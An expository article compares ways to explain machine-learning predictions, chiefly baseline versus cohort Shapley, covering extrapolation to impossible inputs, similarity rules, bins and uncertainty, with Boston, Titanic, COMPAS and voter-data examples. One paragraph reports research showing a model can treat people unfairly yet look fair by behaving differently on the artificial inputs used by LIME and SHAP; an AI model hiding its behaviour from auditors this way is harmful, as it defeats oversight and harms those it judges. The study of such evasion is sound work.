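Hooker and Mentch recommend other ways to remove a variable. An analyst can draw its new values from those that are plausible given the other variables, or delete or shuffle the variable and then train a new model, which makes its predictions on the kind of data it was trained on. In their simulations these methods agreed, and they gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ less importance as the correlation rose, because each variable could replace the other. These methods require fitting at least one more model, either of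 the outcome or of the variables.

The choice matters in real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high on ordinary permutation importance but quite low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. They present this gap as a sign of extrapolation, but it is weaker evidence than the simulations. Retraining lowers the score of any variable whose information is also available from other variables, as with annual income and monthly pay, so the gap could appear without any extrapolation.

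Whether a variable should lose importance because it shares information with another depends on the purpose of the analysis. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses the example of a house's number of rooms and floor area, which carry overlapping information. An analyst who wants each variable's unique contribution should discount both, but one who only wants useful predictors should not.

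Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle. They transform each variable to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between variables. One of their test cases is Hooker and Mentch's ten-variable model, which satisfies that condition by construction, so success there is weak evidence that the method works on data like Boston's, where some regions contain no observations.

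### LIME

Permutation importance is global. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box in the neighbourhood of the target. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the target as a list of pieces, all of them present. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method's variants, gives the usual choices: words for a text, and patches of neighbouring pixels for an image.
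2. Draw many altered copies. For each copy, choose at random how many pieces to keep and which ones, and remove or replace the rest.
3. Turn each copy back into an input that the black box accepts, and record the prediction.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the target.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted predictions, typically a linear one with few terms. Pieces with large coefficients count as important.

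LIME uses artificial inputs in steps 2 and 3. Removing half the words from a sentence rarely leaves one that anybody would write, and a photograph with blank patches is unlike those in the training set. In a table of data about people, LIME has to fill in new values for some variables. In their comparison of methods, Mase and colleagues group LIME with those that use unobserved combinations of values and assume that the variables are independent.

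Hooker and Mentch take the opposite view, that methods such as LIME "do not suffer from extrapolation". They regard LIME as an approximation to the slope of *f* at the target, and a slope depends only on inputs very close to a real one. However, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately draw samples both near the target and far from it, and rely on the weights to reduce the influence of the distant ones. Those weights measure only closeness to the target, so an input that could not occur can still get a high weight. For example, if a patient's oxygen was measured once, the minimum, average and maximum are equal, and raising the minimum alone by even a tiny amount gives values that no patient could have.

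Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that shrinking the neighbourhood also has a drawback. If a prediction jumps at a threshold in a gap between two groups of observations, the slope within a small neighbourhood will be close to zero at every real observation, and the variable behind the jump will wrongly seem unimportant. Whatever the neighbourhood's size, the random draws make the fitted coefficients uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

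### How often it happens

In an appendix to the 2020 version of their first paper, Mase and colleagues estimated how common unrealistic inputs are. They called an input realistic if at least one observation in the data was similar to it on every variable. Two values counted as similar if they differed by no more than a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0.05 to 1.

They then created artificial inputs by drawing each variable independently from its own column, as some marginal Shapley methods do. For comparison, they set aside 10%, 20% or 30% of the real rows and checked how many of those had a similar row among the rest. This comparison is essential, because even a real person may resemble nobody else in the data. They averaged the results over 100 runs. At a threshold of 0.2 they were:

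| | Titanic passengers | Boston neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1,045 | 506 |
| Variables | 6 | 13 |
| Realistic among held-out real rows | 90–96% | over 90% |
| Realistic among independent draws | 86% | about 13% |

Mixing did little harm in the Titanic data, but in the Boston data it produced a combination unlike any real neighbourhood about seven times out of eight. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the larger number of variables and partly to strong patterns between pairs of them, such as crime and lot size. The number of variables cannot explain the difference by itself, since the held-out neighbourhoods also had to match on all 13 and more than 90% of them did, but more variables do mean more relationships for independent draws to break.

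These percentages depend on the similarity rule. A loose enough threshold would count every input as realistic, and a strict enough one would reject most of the held-out rows too. The gap between the percentages for real and artificial rows at the same threshold is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. The rule also checks each variable separately, so it can accept an impossible input. With a tolerance of 10 points, for example, it would accept an impossible blood pressure of 92 over 98 if a real patient had a reading of 100 over 90.

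Drawing all 13 variables separately also mixes observations more than many methods do. Permutation importance moves one variable at a time, and all baseline Shapley mixes only two observations in each hybrid. For one Titanic passenger, Mase and colleagues divided the Shapley values into parts from realistic and unrealistic inputs. A substantial share of the baseline Shapley values came from unrealistic inputs, partly because the baseline was the average passenger. The share was much smaller for all baseline Shapley, where sex and ticket class would have remained the top two variables however one reassigned the unrealistic part. In the Boston data, however, an unrealistic input seems to have determined which variable ranked first for one house.

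### Uses for unobserved inputs, and the edge of the possible

Mase and colleagues accept artificial inputs for some purposes. In their 2023 article, they describe permutation importance as a "one way diagnostic". If a model stays accurate after a variable is shuffled, even though many of the shuffled rows are bizarre, it can hardly be relying on that variable. If accuracy collapses, the variable may be important, or the model may merely extrapolate badly.

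Reyero Lobo and colleagues provide some support for trusting low scores. They propose that an importance measure should be zero exactly when a variable adds no information beyond what the others provide, and they show that many existing measures meet this standard for an ideal predictor. Such a predictor ignores the useless variable even at impossible inputs, so shuffling that variable doesn't change the predictions. They expect trained models to come close to this ideal, and their experiments with several kinds of model support this. But a trained model can fall short, as Hooker and Mentch's forest did when its predictions varied with a useless variable in the empty corners. Permutation importance and its conditional version can also rank the other variables differently, even when both give zero to the same variables.

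A combination missing from the data may also be possible. Between 4% and 10% of the held-out Titanic passengers counted as unrealistic, although all of them were real people. A lender will eventually meet an applicant unlike any previous one, and may reasonably want to know in advance what the model would do. It therefore seems sensible to allow unobserved inputs as long as they are possible.

It is difficult to tell which inputs are impossible, because a combination that is missing from a sample may be impossible or may be missing by chance. If one neighbourhood in 500 had both high crime and large lots, a random sample of 506 would contain no such neighbourhood about 36% of the time.

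With many variables, most combinations of values never appear in the data. If we divide each of the 13 Boston variables into "high" and "low", there are 8,192 possible combinations, and the 506 neighbourhoods leave at least 93% of them empty. Plotting the variables in pairs reveals only the simplest patterns. Mase and colleagues construct an example with three yes-or-no variables in which seven of the eight combinations occur. Every pair of values appears somewhere in the data, so no two-way table would show that the eighth combination is impossible.

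Software can flag inputs that seem to lie outside the data, and some importance methods fit a model of the data distribution to avoid them, but both approaches must draw the boundary from the same limited sample. Mase and colleagues consider this "exceedingly difficult" and chose a stricter rule for cohort Shapley, which uses only recorded combinations of values. These can still include impossible combinations if the records contain errors. For example, if a clerical error shows someone graduating before birth and nobody corrects it, the method will treat that combination as valid.

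## How cohort Shapley works

A Shapley value needs a number for every subset of the variables. Baseline and marginal Shapley get these numbers by running the model on hybrid inputs. Cohort Shapley gets them by averaging predictions that the model has already made for real observations. As Mase and colleagues introduced it in 2019, the method has five steps:

1. Choose the target *t* from the recorded observations.
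2. For each variable separately, mark every observation as similar to the target or not similar.
3. For every subset *u* of the variables, collect the observations that are similar to the target on all the variables in *u*. They form the cohort of *u*.
4. Average the model's predictions within each cohort.
5. Apply the Shapley formula to these averages.

Step 2 requires a similarity function for each variable. For a yes-or-no variable, the natural rule is that two values are similar if they are equal. For a variable like income, an analyst can count any value within a chosen distance of the target's as similar, and the choice of distance can change the results.

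In symbols, let sₜⱼ(xᵢⱼ) be 1 if observation *i* is similar to the target on variable *j*, and 0 otherwise. The cohort of *u* is then

Cₜ(*u*) = { *i* : sₜⱼ(xᵢⱼ) = 1 for every *j* in *u* }

If |Cₜ(*u*)| is the number of observations in the cohort, their mean prediction is

ȳₜ(*u*) = (1/|Cₜ(*u*)|) Σ *f*(**x**ᵢ), summing over every *i* in Cₜ(*u*)

The value function is the difference between this mean and the mean ȳ of all the predictions, *v*(*u*) = ȳₜ(*u*) − ȳ. Putting it into the Shapley formula gives

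φⱼ = Σᵤ [ |*u*|! (*d* − |*u*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ ȳₜ(*u* ∪ {*j*}) − ȳₜ(*u*) ]

where the sum again runs over every subset *u* that does not contain *j*. The overall mean ȳ cancels out of each difference, so subtracting it only serves to make *v*(∅) zero.

The empty subset imposes no conditions, so its cohort is the whole data set. Each variable we add to *u* removes any observations that don't resemble the target on that variable. Mase and colleagues call this refining the cohort. No cohort is empty, because the target always resembles itself.

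Owen illustrates the refinement with five people, each with a colour and a breakfast. The target, person 5, has blue and eggs. Person 3 has blue and cereal, persons 1 and 4 have red and eggs, and person 2 has red and cereal. The cohort for colour is therefore {3, 5}, the cohort for breakfast is {1, 4, 5}, and the cohort for both is {5}.

Suppose a model gives persons 1 to 5 the invented scores 10, 20, 60, 30 and 80. The average score is 40 for everyone, 70 for the colour cohort, 40 for the breakfast cohort and 80 for the target alone. Colour adds 30 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 35. Breakfast adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its attribution is 5. The two attributions sum to 40, the amount by which the target's score exceeds the average for everyone.

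The attributions sum to the last cohort's mean prediction minus the overall mean. The last cohort contains the target and any other observations that match it on every variable. Under an equality rule, if the analysis includes every input to the model, these observations all have the same prediction, so the sum equals the target's own deviation from the average. Under a distance rule, the last cohort can include near matches with different predictions, and the sum then differs slightly from the target's deviation.

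### Changing what we know about the target

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, describe cohort Shapley as concealing the target's values, whereas baseline Shapley replaces them.

The refused loan applicant is 24. If we know only that she applied, our best guess at her score is the average score of all applicants. Once we learn her age, our best guess becomes the average score of recorded applicants of about 24, with their actual incomes, debts and work records. None of them has thirty years of work experience, so the calculation never includes that combination. Cohort Shapley credits age with the change in the guess when we reveal her age, averaged over all the orders in which we could reveal her four values.

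If similarity means equality on every variable, the method is exactly conditional Shapley, with the recorded data serving as the distribution.

A large cohort value for age means that knowing the applicant's age is informative about her score, whereas a large baseline value means that the score moves when we enter a different age. The cohort value could be large just because young applicants have short work records, which the model penalises, so the applicant can't use it to decide what to change.

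Some cohorts will be small, especially when *u* contains many variables, and an average over two or three observations can be unreliable. Mase and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019 but judged such averages much better determined than predictions for extreme or impossible inputs. That seems right for an input far outside the data, but it is less clear that the average is the better guide when a hybrid is only slightly unusual.

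### An example with three variables

In their 2023 article, Mase and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. There are three variables, each 0 or 1, and the model is *f*(**x**) = *x*₁ − 2*x*₂. The model does not use *x*₃, which could stand for a person's race, for example. The target is observation 1, for which all three variables equal 0.

| Observation | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Prediction |
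|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Two observations are similar on a variable if they have the same value for it. The three variables have eight subsets, so there are eight cohorts. The last column of the next table gives the cohort means when observation 7 is missing.

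| Variables revealed | Cohort | Mean, all eight inputs | Mean without observation 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| *x*₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| *x*₂ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₃ | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃ | 1, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| *x*₂, *x*₃ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that all eight inputs are equally common. The target's prediction is 0 and the average is −1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide. Over the six orders, the average change from revealing *x*₁ is

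φ₁ = (1/6) × [ 2(−1 + 1/2) + 2(0 − 1/2) + (0 − 1/2) + (−1 + 1/2) ] = −1/2

In any order, revealing *x*₁ = 0 lowers the mean by 1/2, revealing *x*₂ = 0 raises it by 1, and revealing *x*₃ = 0 leaves it unchanged. The values are therefore −1/2, 1 and 0, which add up to 1/2.

The sign of an attribution depends on the target as well as the model. The coefficient of *x*₂ is −2, but its attribution is positive because the target has *x*₂ = 0, the lower of the two possible values. For a target with *x*₂ = 1, the attribution would be −1.

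### When one combination is impossible

Now suppose that (1, 1, 0) cannot occur, so observation 7 is missing and the other seven inputs are equally common. This makes the three variables dependent. Observation 7 belonged to only two cohorts, the whole data set and the cohort for *x*₃, so only those two means change. The average of all predictions becomes −3/7, which leaves 3/7 to divide among the variables.

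The same calculation with the new means gives

φ₁ = (1/6) × [ 2(−4/7) + 2(−1/2) − 1/2 − 2/3 ] = −139/252 ≈ −0.55

φ₂ = (1/6) × [ 2(13/14) + 2(1) + 1 + 5/6 ] = 239/252 ≈ 0.95

φ₃ = (1/6) × [ 2(2/21) + 2(0) + 0 + 0 ] = 8/252 ≈ 0.03

These add up to 108/252, which is 3/7.

The third variable gets credit although the model still does not use it. Its credit comes entirely from the two orders in which we reveal it first. *x*₁ equals 1 in three of the seven possible inputs, and so does *x*₂. Both variables equal 1 in only one of the three inputs with *x*₃ = 0, though not in the same one. Learning that *x*₃ = 0 thus lowers the chance that *x*₁ = 1 from 3/7 to 1/3, which lowers the expected prediction by 2/21. It lowers the chance that *x*₂ = 1 by the same amount, and since *x*₂ has a coefficient of −2, this raises the expected prediction by 4/21. The expected prediction therefore rises by 2/21, from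 −3/7 to −1/3.

Revealing *x*₃ after either of the other variables adds nothing. The missing combination has both *x*₁ and *x*₂ equal to 1, so its absence no longer matters once we know that one of them is 0. The two orders that reveal *x*₃ first contribute 2/21 each, and the average over all six orders is 2/63, or 8/252.

The dependence also changes the credit for the two variables that the model uses. All baseline Shapley, which averages over every observation as the reference, gives −3/7, 6/7 and 0, or −108/252, 216/252 and 0. These values also add up to 3/7, and each reflects only the variable's own term in the formula. Cohort Shapley gives *x*₁ a more negative value, partly because learning that *x*₁ = 0 raises the chance that *x*₂ = 1 from 3/7 to 1/2, and *x*₂ = 1 lowers the prediction.

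Mase and colleagues also try a model with an interaction, *f*(**x**) = *x*₁*x*₂(1 − *x*₃), which equals 1 for the input (1, 1, 0) and 0 otherwise. Suppose all eight inputs are equally common and the target is (0, 0, 0). The overall mean is then 1/8, the mean for the *x*₃ cohort is 1/4, and the other six cohort means are 0. The cohort Shapley values are −1/12 each for *x*₁ and *x*₂, and 1/24 for *x*₃. The first two are negative because learning that *x*₁ = 0 or *x*₂ = 0 rules out a prediction of 1. The third is positive because learning only that *x*₃ = 0 raises the probability of that prediction.

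If (1, 1, 0) is impossible, every recorded prediction is 0, and so are all three cohort Shapley values. Baseline Shapley can still produce nonzero values. Suppose the reference is observation 8, (1, 1, 1), whose prediction is 0, like the target's. Changing *x*₃ first gives the hybrid input (1, 1, 0), for which the model returns 1. Averaging over the six orders gives −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3. These sum to 0, as efficiency requires, but all three depend on the model's prediction for an impossible input.

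### One Boston neighbourhood, explained twice

In a real data set, nobody can list the impossible inputs in advance. In the 2020 version of their first paper, Mase and colleagues compared baseline and cohort Shapley on case 205 of the Boston housing data. Their model predicts a neighbourhood's median house value in thousands of dollars. They fitted it with XGBoost, which builds decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before them.

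The baseline was an artificial neighbourhood with the average value of every variable. The model predicted 28.38 for case 205 and 13.43 for the baseline, so the baseline Shapley values summed to the difference, 14.95. For cohort Shapley, two values of a variable counted as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles.

The two methods disagreed sharply about crime:

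| | Baseline Shapley | Cohort Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attributions | Crime rate, number of rooms, share of lower-status residents | Number of rooms, share of large lots, share of lower-status residents |
| Crime rate | First | Among the last |
| Share of large lots | Zero | Among the top three |
| Remaining variables | Little impact | A very gradual decline |

Mase and colleagues trace crime's high ranking to one hybrid input, which combines the neighbourhood's large lots with the average crime rate and resembles no neighbourhood in the data. The model predicted 14.17 for this input, only slightly more than for the baseline. If the hybrid also keeps all the neighbourhood's other values, then changing the crime rate last, from the average to the neighbourhood's own, raises the prediction by 28.38 − 14.17 = 14.21, almost all of the total of 14.95.

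They think the model was extrapolating and that its prediction of 14.17 is unreliable, which inflated the credit for crime. They present this as an interpretation, using the words "we think" and "we believe", and Mase and colleagues' 2021 account of the case on a Hitachi blog is equally cautious. In support, the paper's appendix reports that a substantial proportion of the baseline values for case 205 comes from unrealistic inputs, but an unrealistic input can still have a sensible prediction. The data don't show what houses would have cost in a neighbourhood with those lots and that crime rate, so nobody can check whether 14.17 is too low.

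They also give a second reason for the gap. Refining the cohort on crime removes far fewer neighbourhoods than refining on the number of rooms. Many neighbourhoods have about as little crime as this one, so learning its crime rate does little to help predict its house prices. Cohort Shapley could therefore rank crime low even if the model were perfectly reliable. The case shows that the two methods can disagree completely about the top variable, but not how much of the disagreement is due to extrapolation.

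The large-lot variable shows the reverse pattern. The model uses it little or not at all, so baseline Shapley attributes nothing to it. Mase and colleagues point out that neighbourhoods with many large lots never have a high share of lower-status residents. Refining on large lots therefore removes the neighbourhoods with the highest shares, which raises the average prediction. The same mechanism gave *x*₃ its 8/252, but here it is strong enough to put the variable in the top three.

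Mase and colleagues chose case 205 because some of its hybrid inputs would lie far from any real data, so it is not a typical case. They say that they did not search for the most extreme example and that many other neighbourhoods have the same property.

### Recorded inputs and predictions are enough

Baseline Shapley needs to run the model on new inputs. Cohort Shapley needs only a table with each observation's variables and its prediction. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, sort importance methods by how much access to the model they require:

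- A model-based method works for only one kind of model. TreeSHAP, for example, computes Shapley values quickly but only for models made of decision trees.
- A model-agnostic method works for any model, but someone has to be able to run it. Baseline Shapley is one.
- A model-free method needs only the recorded inputs and predictions.

Cohort Shapley is model-free, meaning that it can work without access to the model. It was the only one of the eight methods Mase and colleagues compared in 2023 that could do so, although Hama and colleagues identified another approach, which trains a second black box for the purpose.

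Cohort Shapley can be computed without access to the model, which matters most when the model is a trade secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on their risk of committing another crime. Researchers have no access to its formula, but the news organisation ProPublica published scores and personal details for several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida. Mase and colleagues could apply cohort Shapley to these records even though Northpointe had trained the tool on other data and with more variables than the records contain. An outside auditor cannot compute baseline Shapley for COMPAS, because only Northpointe can score a hybrid defendant.

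Relying on recorded inputs also protects against one form of deception. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can treat real people unfairly and still appear fair in LIME and SHAP explanations by behaving differently on the artificial inputs those methods create. Cohort means include no artificial inputs, so this trick cannot affect them, although a company could still supply a false table of predictions.

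Cohort Shapley cannot predict what the model would do with an applicant unlike anyone on record, and an analyst who can run the model has no way to use that ability within the method. To explain a new applicant's score, the analyst has to add her and her prediction to the table. If nobody else in the table resembles her on a particular variable, revealing that variable first reduces the cohort to her alone. In that order, the variable gets the whole difference between her prediction and the average prediction.

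### Outcomes, errors and other quantities

Cohort Shapley can average any number recorded for each observation, not only a model's prediction. If that number records whether each borrower actually repaid, the attributions describe which of the target's characteristics go together with repayment among similar people, without using a model. Hama and colleagues suggest that variables important in this sense should also play a role in a good predictive model.

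Mase and colleagues noted in their first paper that applying the method to outcomes amounts to explaining a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts each case from the average outcome of similar cases. The method can handle two borrowers with identical records and different outcomes because it averages over both. But one person's outcome is partly luck, and if the target is alone in the last cohort, the total includes that luck. The efficiency axiom then requires the method to divide it among the variables as if they explained it.

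An analyst can also use cohort Shapley to explain the model's errors. The residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction, *y* − *f*(**x**), and a variable that is important for the residuals points to something the model handles badly. A method that creates hybrid inputs cannot do this, even with full access to the model. It can compute a prediction for a hybrid borrower, but that borrower never existed and so has no actual outcome.

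By the additivity axiom, the attribution for the residual equals the attribution for the outcome minus the attribution for the prediction. Suppose that for one borrower, low income has a value of −0.10 for the predicted chance of repayment and −0.04 for actual repayment (invented numbers). Its value for the residual is then −0.04 − (−0.10) = 0.06. Learning the borrower's income lowers the prediction more than it lowers the repayment rate of similar people, which suggests that the model is too pessimistic about people with low incomes.

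Fairness researchers often care about one particular kind of error. For COMPAS, Mase and colleagues gave each defendant a 1 if the tool predicted a new crime and none followed, and a 0 otherwise. Cohort Shapley applied to these numbers measures how much each characteristic contributes to a false alarm.

An analyst could take the median of each cohort's predictions instead of the mean, or ignore the predictions and count the cohort's members. Owen's slides describe a measure called uniqueness Shapley, whose value function is minus the base-2 logarithm of the cohort's size. A variable then gets one bit each time revealing it halves the number of people who could be the target.

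In the example with colours and breakfasts, singling out person 5 from five people takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Colour reduces the cohort from five people to two if it comes first and from three to one if it comes second, so it contributes about 1.45 bits on average. Breakfast reduces the cohort from five to three or from two to one, so it contributes about 0.87 bits on average. Colour identifies person 5 better because fewer people share their colour than their breakfast.

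## Deciding who counts as similar

To explain the refused applicant's score, an analyst has to decide which other applicants count as similar to her on each variable. This is easy for a yes-or-no variable. But if she earns $41,250, there may be nobody else with exactly that income, and the analyst needs a looser rule. Mase and colleagues list several options in their papers:

| Rule | An observation is similar to the target if | Mutual | Transitive |
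|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | the two values are the same | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed distance | the values differ by at most *δ* | Yes | No |
| Relative distance | the values differ by at most a fraction *δ* of the target's value | No | No |
| Bins | both values fall in the same range | Yes | Yes |

A similarity rule is mutual if swapping the target with the other observation never changes whether the two count as similar. A rule based on relative distance is not mutual. With a tolerance of 10%, someone earning $100,000 is similar to a target earning $111,000, because the $11,000 gap is less than 10% of $111,000. If the person earning $100,000 is the target instead, the gap is more than 10% of $100,000, so the two are not similar.

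A rule is transitive if, whenever A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A is also similar to C. In the 2020 version of their first paper, Mase and colleagues wrote that a fixed distance gives an equivalence relation, and is therefore transitive. This is wrong for any tolerance above zero. With a tolerance of 1, for example, 1 is similar to 2 and 2 is similar to 3, but 1 is not similar to 3. Their 2023 article corrects the mistake and describes bins, but not the distance rules, as transitive.

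Transitivity simplifies the analysis because it sorts the observations into separate groups. If every variable is binned, cohort Shapley is the same as conditional Shapley on the binned variables, and two people who share all their bins get identical attributions. The drawback is that cut-offs can separate people with nearly equal values. For the COMPAS data, Mase and colleagues used the age groups under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45, so a defendant aged 24 counts as dissimilar to one aged 25, who counts as similar to one aged 45. A distance rule avoids this by centring the range of similar values on the target.

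A rule that counts nearby values as similar needs a scale for distance. For the Titanic data, Mase and colleagues required passengers to match exactly on sex, ticket class and the two counts of relatives aboard, but let age and fare differ by up to a tenth of each variable's range. The range depends on the two most extreme values, so a single very expensive ticket would widen the fare tolerance for every passenger. The percentile-based rule they used for the Boston data doesn't have this weakness.

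### How many bins

Mase and colleagues borrow guidance on the number of bins from three studies of other problems. In the first, *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (2008), Gelman and Park wanted to explain a regression of votes on income to readers who don't know what a regression is. They split a variable into three groups, discard the middle one, and compare the average outcomes of the top and bottom groups. If the true relationship is linear and the variable has a uniform or normal distribution, this comparison is about as precise as a regression on 80% to 90% of the data. For two distributions with longer tails, the figures are 74% and 69%.

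Mase and colleagues call this a small loss of efficiency, but Gelman and Park write that it "is not minor" and do not want the comparison to replace regression. *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (Gelman, 2015) includes McClelland's objection that the calculation behind Gelman and Park's figures wrongly assumes the same residual variance for both estimates. More importantly, the method discards the middle group, which may well include the target for cohort Shapley.

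The other two studies concern stratification. According to Mase and colleagues, William Cochran found in 1968 that using more than five strata adds little, while Neuhäuser and colleagues put that number at around ten in 2018. Cochran's results rest on linear regression, so Mase and colleagues would add a few strata for curved relationships. Neuhäuser and colleagues studied propensity scores, which estimate each person's probability of receiving a treatment. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* explains that researchers sort people into strata by this score to compare treated and untreated people with similar characteristics. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* reports that five equal strata can remove over 90% of the bias from each characteristic used to build the score, but that recommendations differ.

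A propensity score combines all the characteristics into one number, so five strata divide people into five groups. Cohort Shapley bins each variable separately and then requires matches on several at once, so a number of bins that works well for one variable may be far too many for thirteen. Three bins for each of the 13 Boston variables make about 1.6 million combinations, and five bins make about 1.2 billion, but the data cover only 506 neighbourhoods.

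### How the tolerance changes the answer

Suppose there is one variable, with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five observations. The model is *f*(*x*) = *x*, so the average prediction is 3. The target has the value 5, so its prediction is 2 above the average.

| Tolerance | Cohort | Cohort mean | Attribution | Part of the difference left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
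| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The attribution halves even though the model and the target stay the same. The efficiency axiom still holds, but the fully refined cohort now includes people whose predictions are lower than the target's, so the total to divide among the variables is smaller. An analyst who uses a distance rule or bins should report the difference between the fully refined cohort's mean and the target's prediction, because the attributions don't account for it.

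The target loses so much attribution because it is at the end of the range, where all its neighbours have lower values. For a target of 3, the neighbours on either side balance and the attribution is 0 at every tolerance. Wide tolerances therefore distort explanations of extreme cases the most, and people with extreme scores may be the most likely to ask for an explanation. A relative tolerance adds another distortion. At 20%, the target 5 gets 1.5 and the target 1 gets −2, although both are equally far from the average.

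The tolerance can also change which variable ranks first. Add a yes-or-no variable *x*₂ to the example, with all ten combinations equally common, and let the model be *f*(**x**) = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. For the target (5, 1), *x*₂ gets 1.5 at every tolerance, because only equal values of *x*₂ count as similar. *x*₁ gets 2 at a tolerance of 0, 1.5 at a tolerance of 1, and 1 at a tolerance of 2, so it drops from first to second. Loose rules for numerical variables make yes-or-no variables look more important by comparison.

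### When nobody resembles the target

A very strict rule causes a different problem. Suppose that nobody is similar to the target on even one variable, so every cohort except the full data set contains only the target. Then *v*(*u*) is *f*(**x**ₜ) − ȳ for every subset *u* with at least one variable in it. Whichever variable arrives first reduces the cohort to the target and gets the whole difference, and the later ones add nothing. Each of the *d* variables arrives first in (*d* − 1)! of the *d*! orders, so

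φⱼ = [ *f*(**x**ₜ) − ȳ ] / *d*

If the applicant's score is 40 points below average and there are four variables, each one gets −10, regardless of which variables the model uses. The result satisfies all four axioms but contains no information about the individual variables.

Attributions become more equal well before this extreme. Suppose that the cohorts for single variables are large but every cohort defined by two or more variables contains only the target. A variable can then change the cohort mean only when it is added first or second. After averaging over all orders, the difference between two variables' attributions is the difference between their single-variable cohort means, divided by *d* − 1. With 13 variables, a gap of 12 points between two cohort means becomes a gap of 1 point between the attributions.

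Adding variables makes these small cohorts more common. Suppose that one in five of the other observations is similar to the target on each variable, independently of the other variables. In a data set of 506, the target's cohort then contains on average 101 other observations for one variable, 20 for two, 4 for three and 0.8 for four. With thirteen variables, nine come after the fourth in any order, and adding one of these usually removes no observations because only the target is left. This happens after fewer variables in a smaller data set. It takes more variables when they are dependent, because neighbourhoods that are alike in one way tend to be alike in others.

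Mase and colleagues noted in 2021 that with many variables, the fully refined cohort very commonly contains only the target. This is a problem only when cohorts for just a few variables are also that small. An analyst can widen the tolerances, with the drawback shown above, or leave out some variables. Hama and colleagues replace the yes-or-no rule with soft similarity weights, and other researchers estimate the conditional averages with a second model.

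### How much each variable narrows the field

*What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2021) measures the shrinking of cohorts itself, to find which variables do most to identify a person and to explore privacy risks. The measure is the uniqueness Shapley value from Owen's slides, which assigns a variable one bit for each halving of the cohort. Revealing a variable can never enlarge a cohort, so no share is negative, and a variable gets zero only if everybody has the target's value for it.

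A rare value identifies a person much better than a common one. If a variable splits people 90 to 10 and is independent of the others, it contributes about 3.3 bits for someone in the minority and 0.15 for someone in the majority. The average over everyone is just under half a bit, compared with one bit for an even split. This average is the variable's entropy, a standard measure of information. When variables depend on each other, the average is a weighted sum of conditional entropies, which measure what a variable adds once others are known.

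Seiler and colleagues applied the measure to about 7.5 million registered voters in North Carolina. On average, zip code contributed 8.58 bits and age 5.39, while party, race and gender each contributed between 1 and 1.5. Race contributed 0.53 bits for white voters and 5.44 for Asian voters, who made up about 1% of the voters. They also state that every variable's average value exceeded its entropy. This cannot be right, because the average values add up to the joint entropy, which is never more than the sum of the variables' separate entropies. The published entropies appear to have been calculated with natural logarithms, so they are not in bits.

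They also repeated the calculation with coarser age groups:

| Age recorded in | Age | Zip code | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single years | 5.39 | 8.58 | 1.22 |
| 5-year groups | 3.34 | 8.61 | 1.24 |
| 10-year groups | 2.39 | 8.62 | 1.24 |
| 25-year groups | 1.19 | 8.63 | 1.25 |
| One group for everyone | 0.00 | 8.64 | 1.25 |

Wider age groups lower the value of age and hardly affect the other variables. Seiler and colleagues consider this appropriate because a finer classification reveals more. They suggest choosing the width based on how the variable is likely to be revealed. If a data set will be published with ages in 5-year groups, those are the right bins. Someone explaining a credit score has no such external standard for choosing the width.

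The analysis of database keys also applies to cohort Shapley. A key, such as an account number, is different for everyone, so any cohort that uses it contains only the target. A variable added after the key contributes nothing. Including a key therefore scales down the contributions of the other variables by a factor that averages one half. An analyst would know to leave out account numbers, but an income recorded to the cent has almost the same effect if the similarity rule is equality.

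### Uncertainty from the sample

A different sample of applicants would change the cohort means and therefore the attributions. Mase and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It gives every observation a random weight, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and recomputes the attributions from the weighted cohort means. Repeating this many times produces a range of values for each attribution. For the COMPAS defendants, they repeated it 1,000 times.

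The ordinary bootstrap draws rows at random with replacement, so each resample leaves out some rows, possibly including the target. The Bayesian bootstrap lowers the weight of some rows but never removes any, so the target stays in all its cohorts. The method therefore works for one person's attributions as well as for averages over a group.

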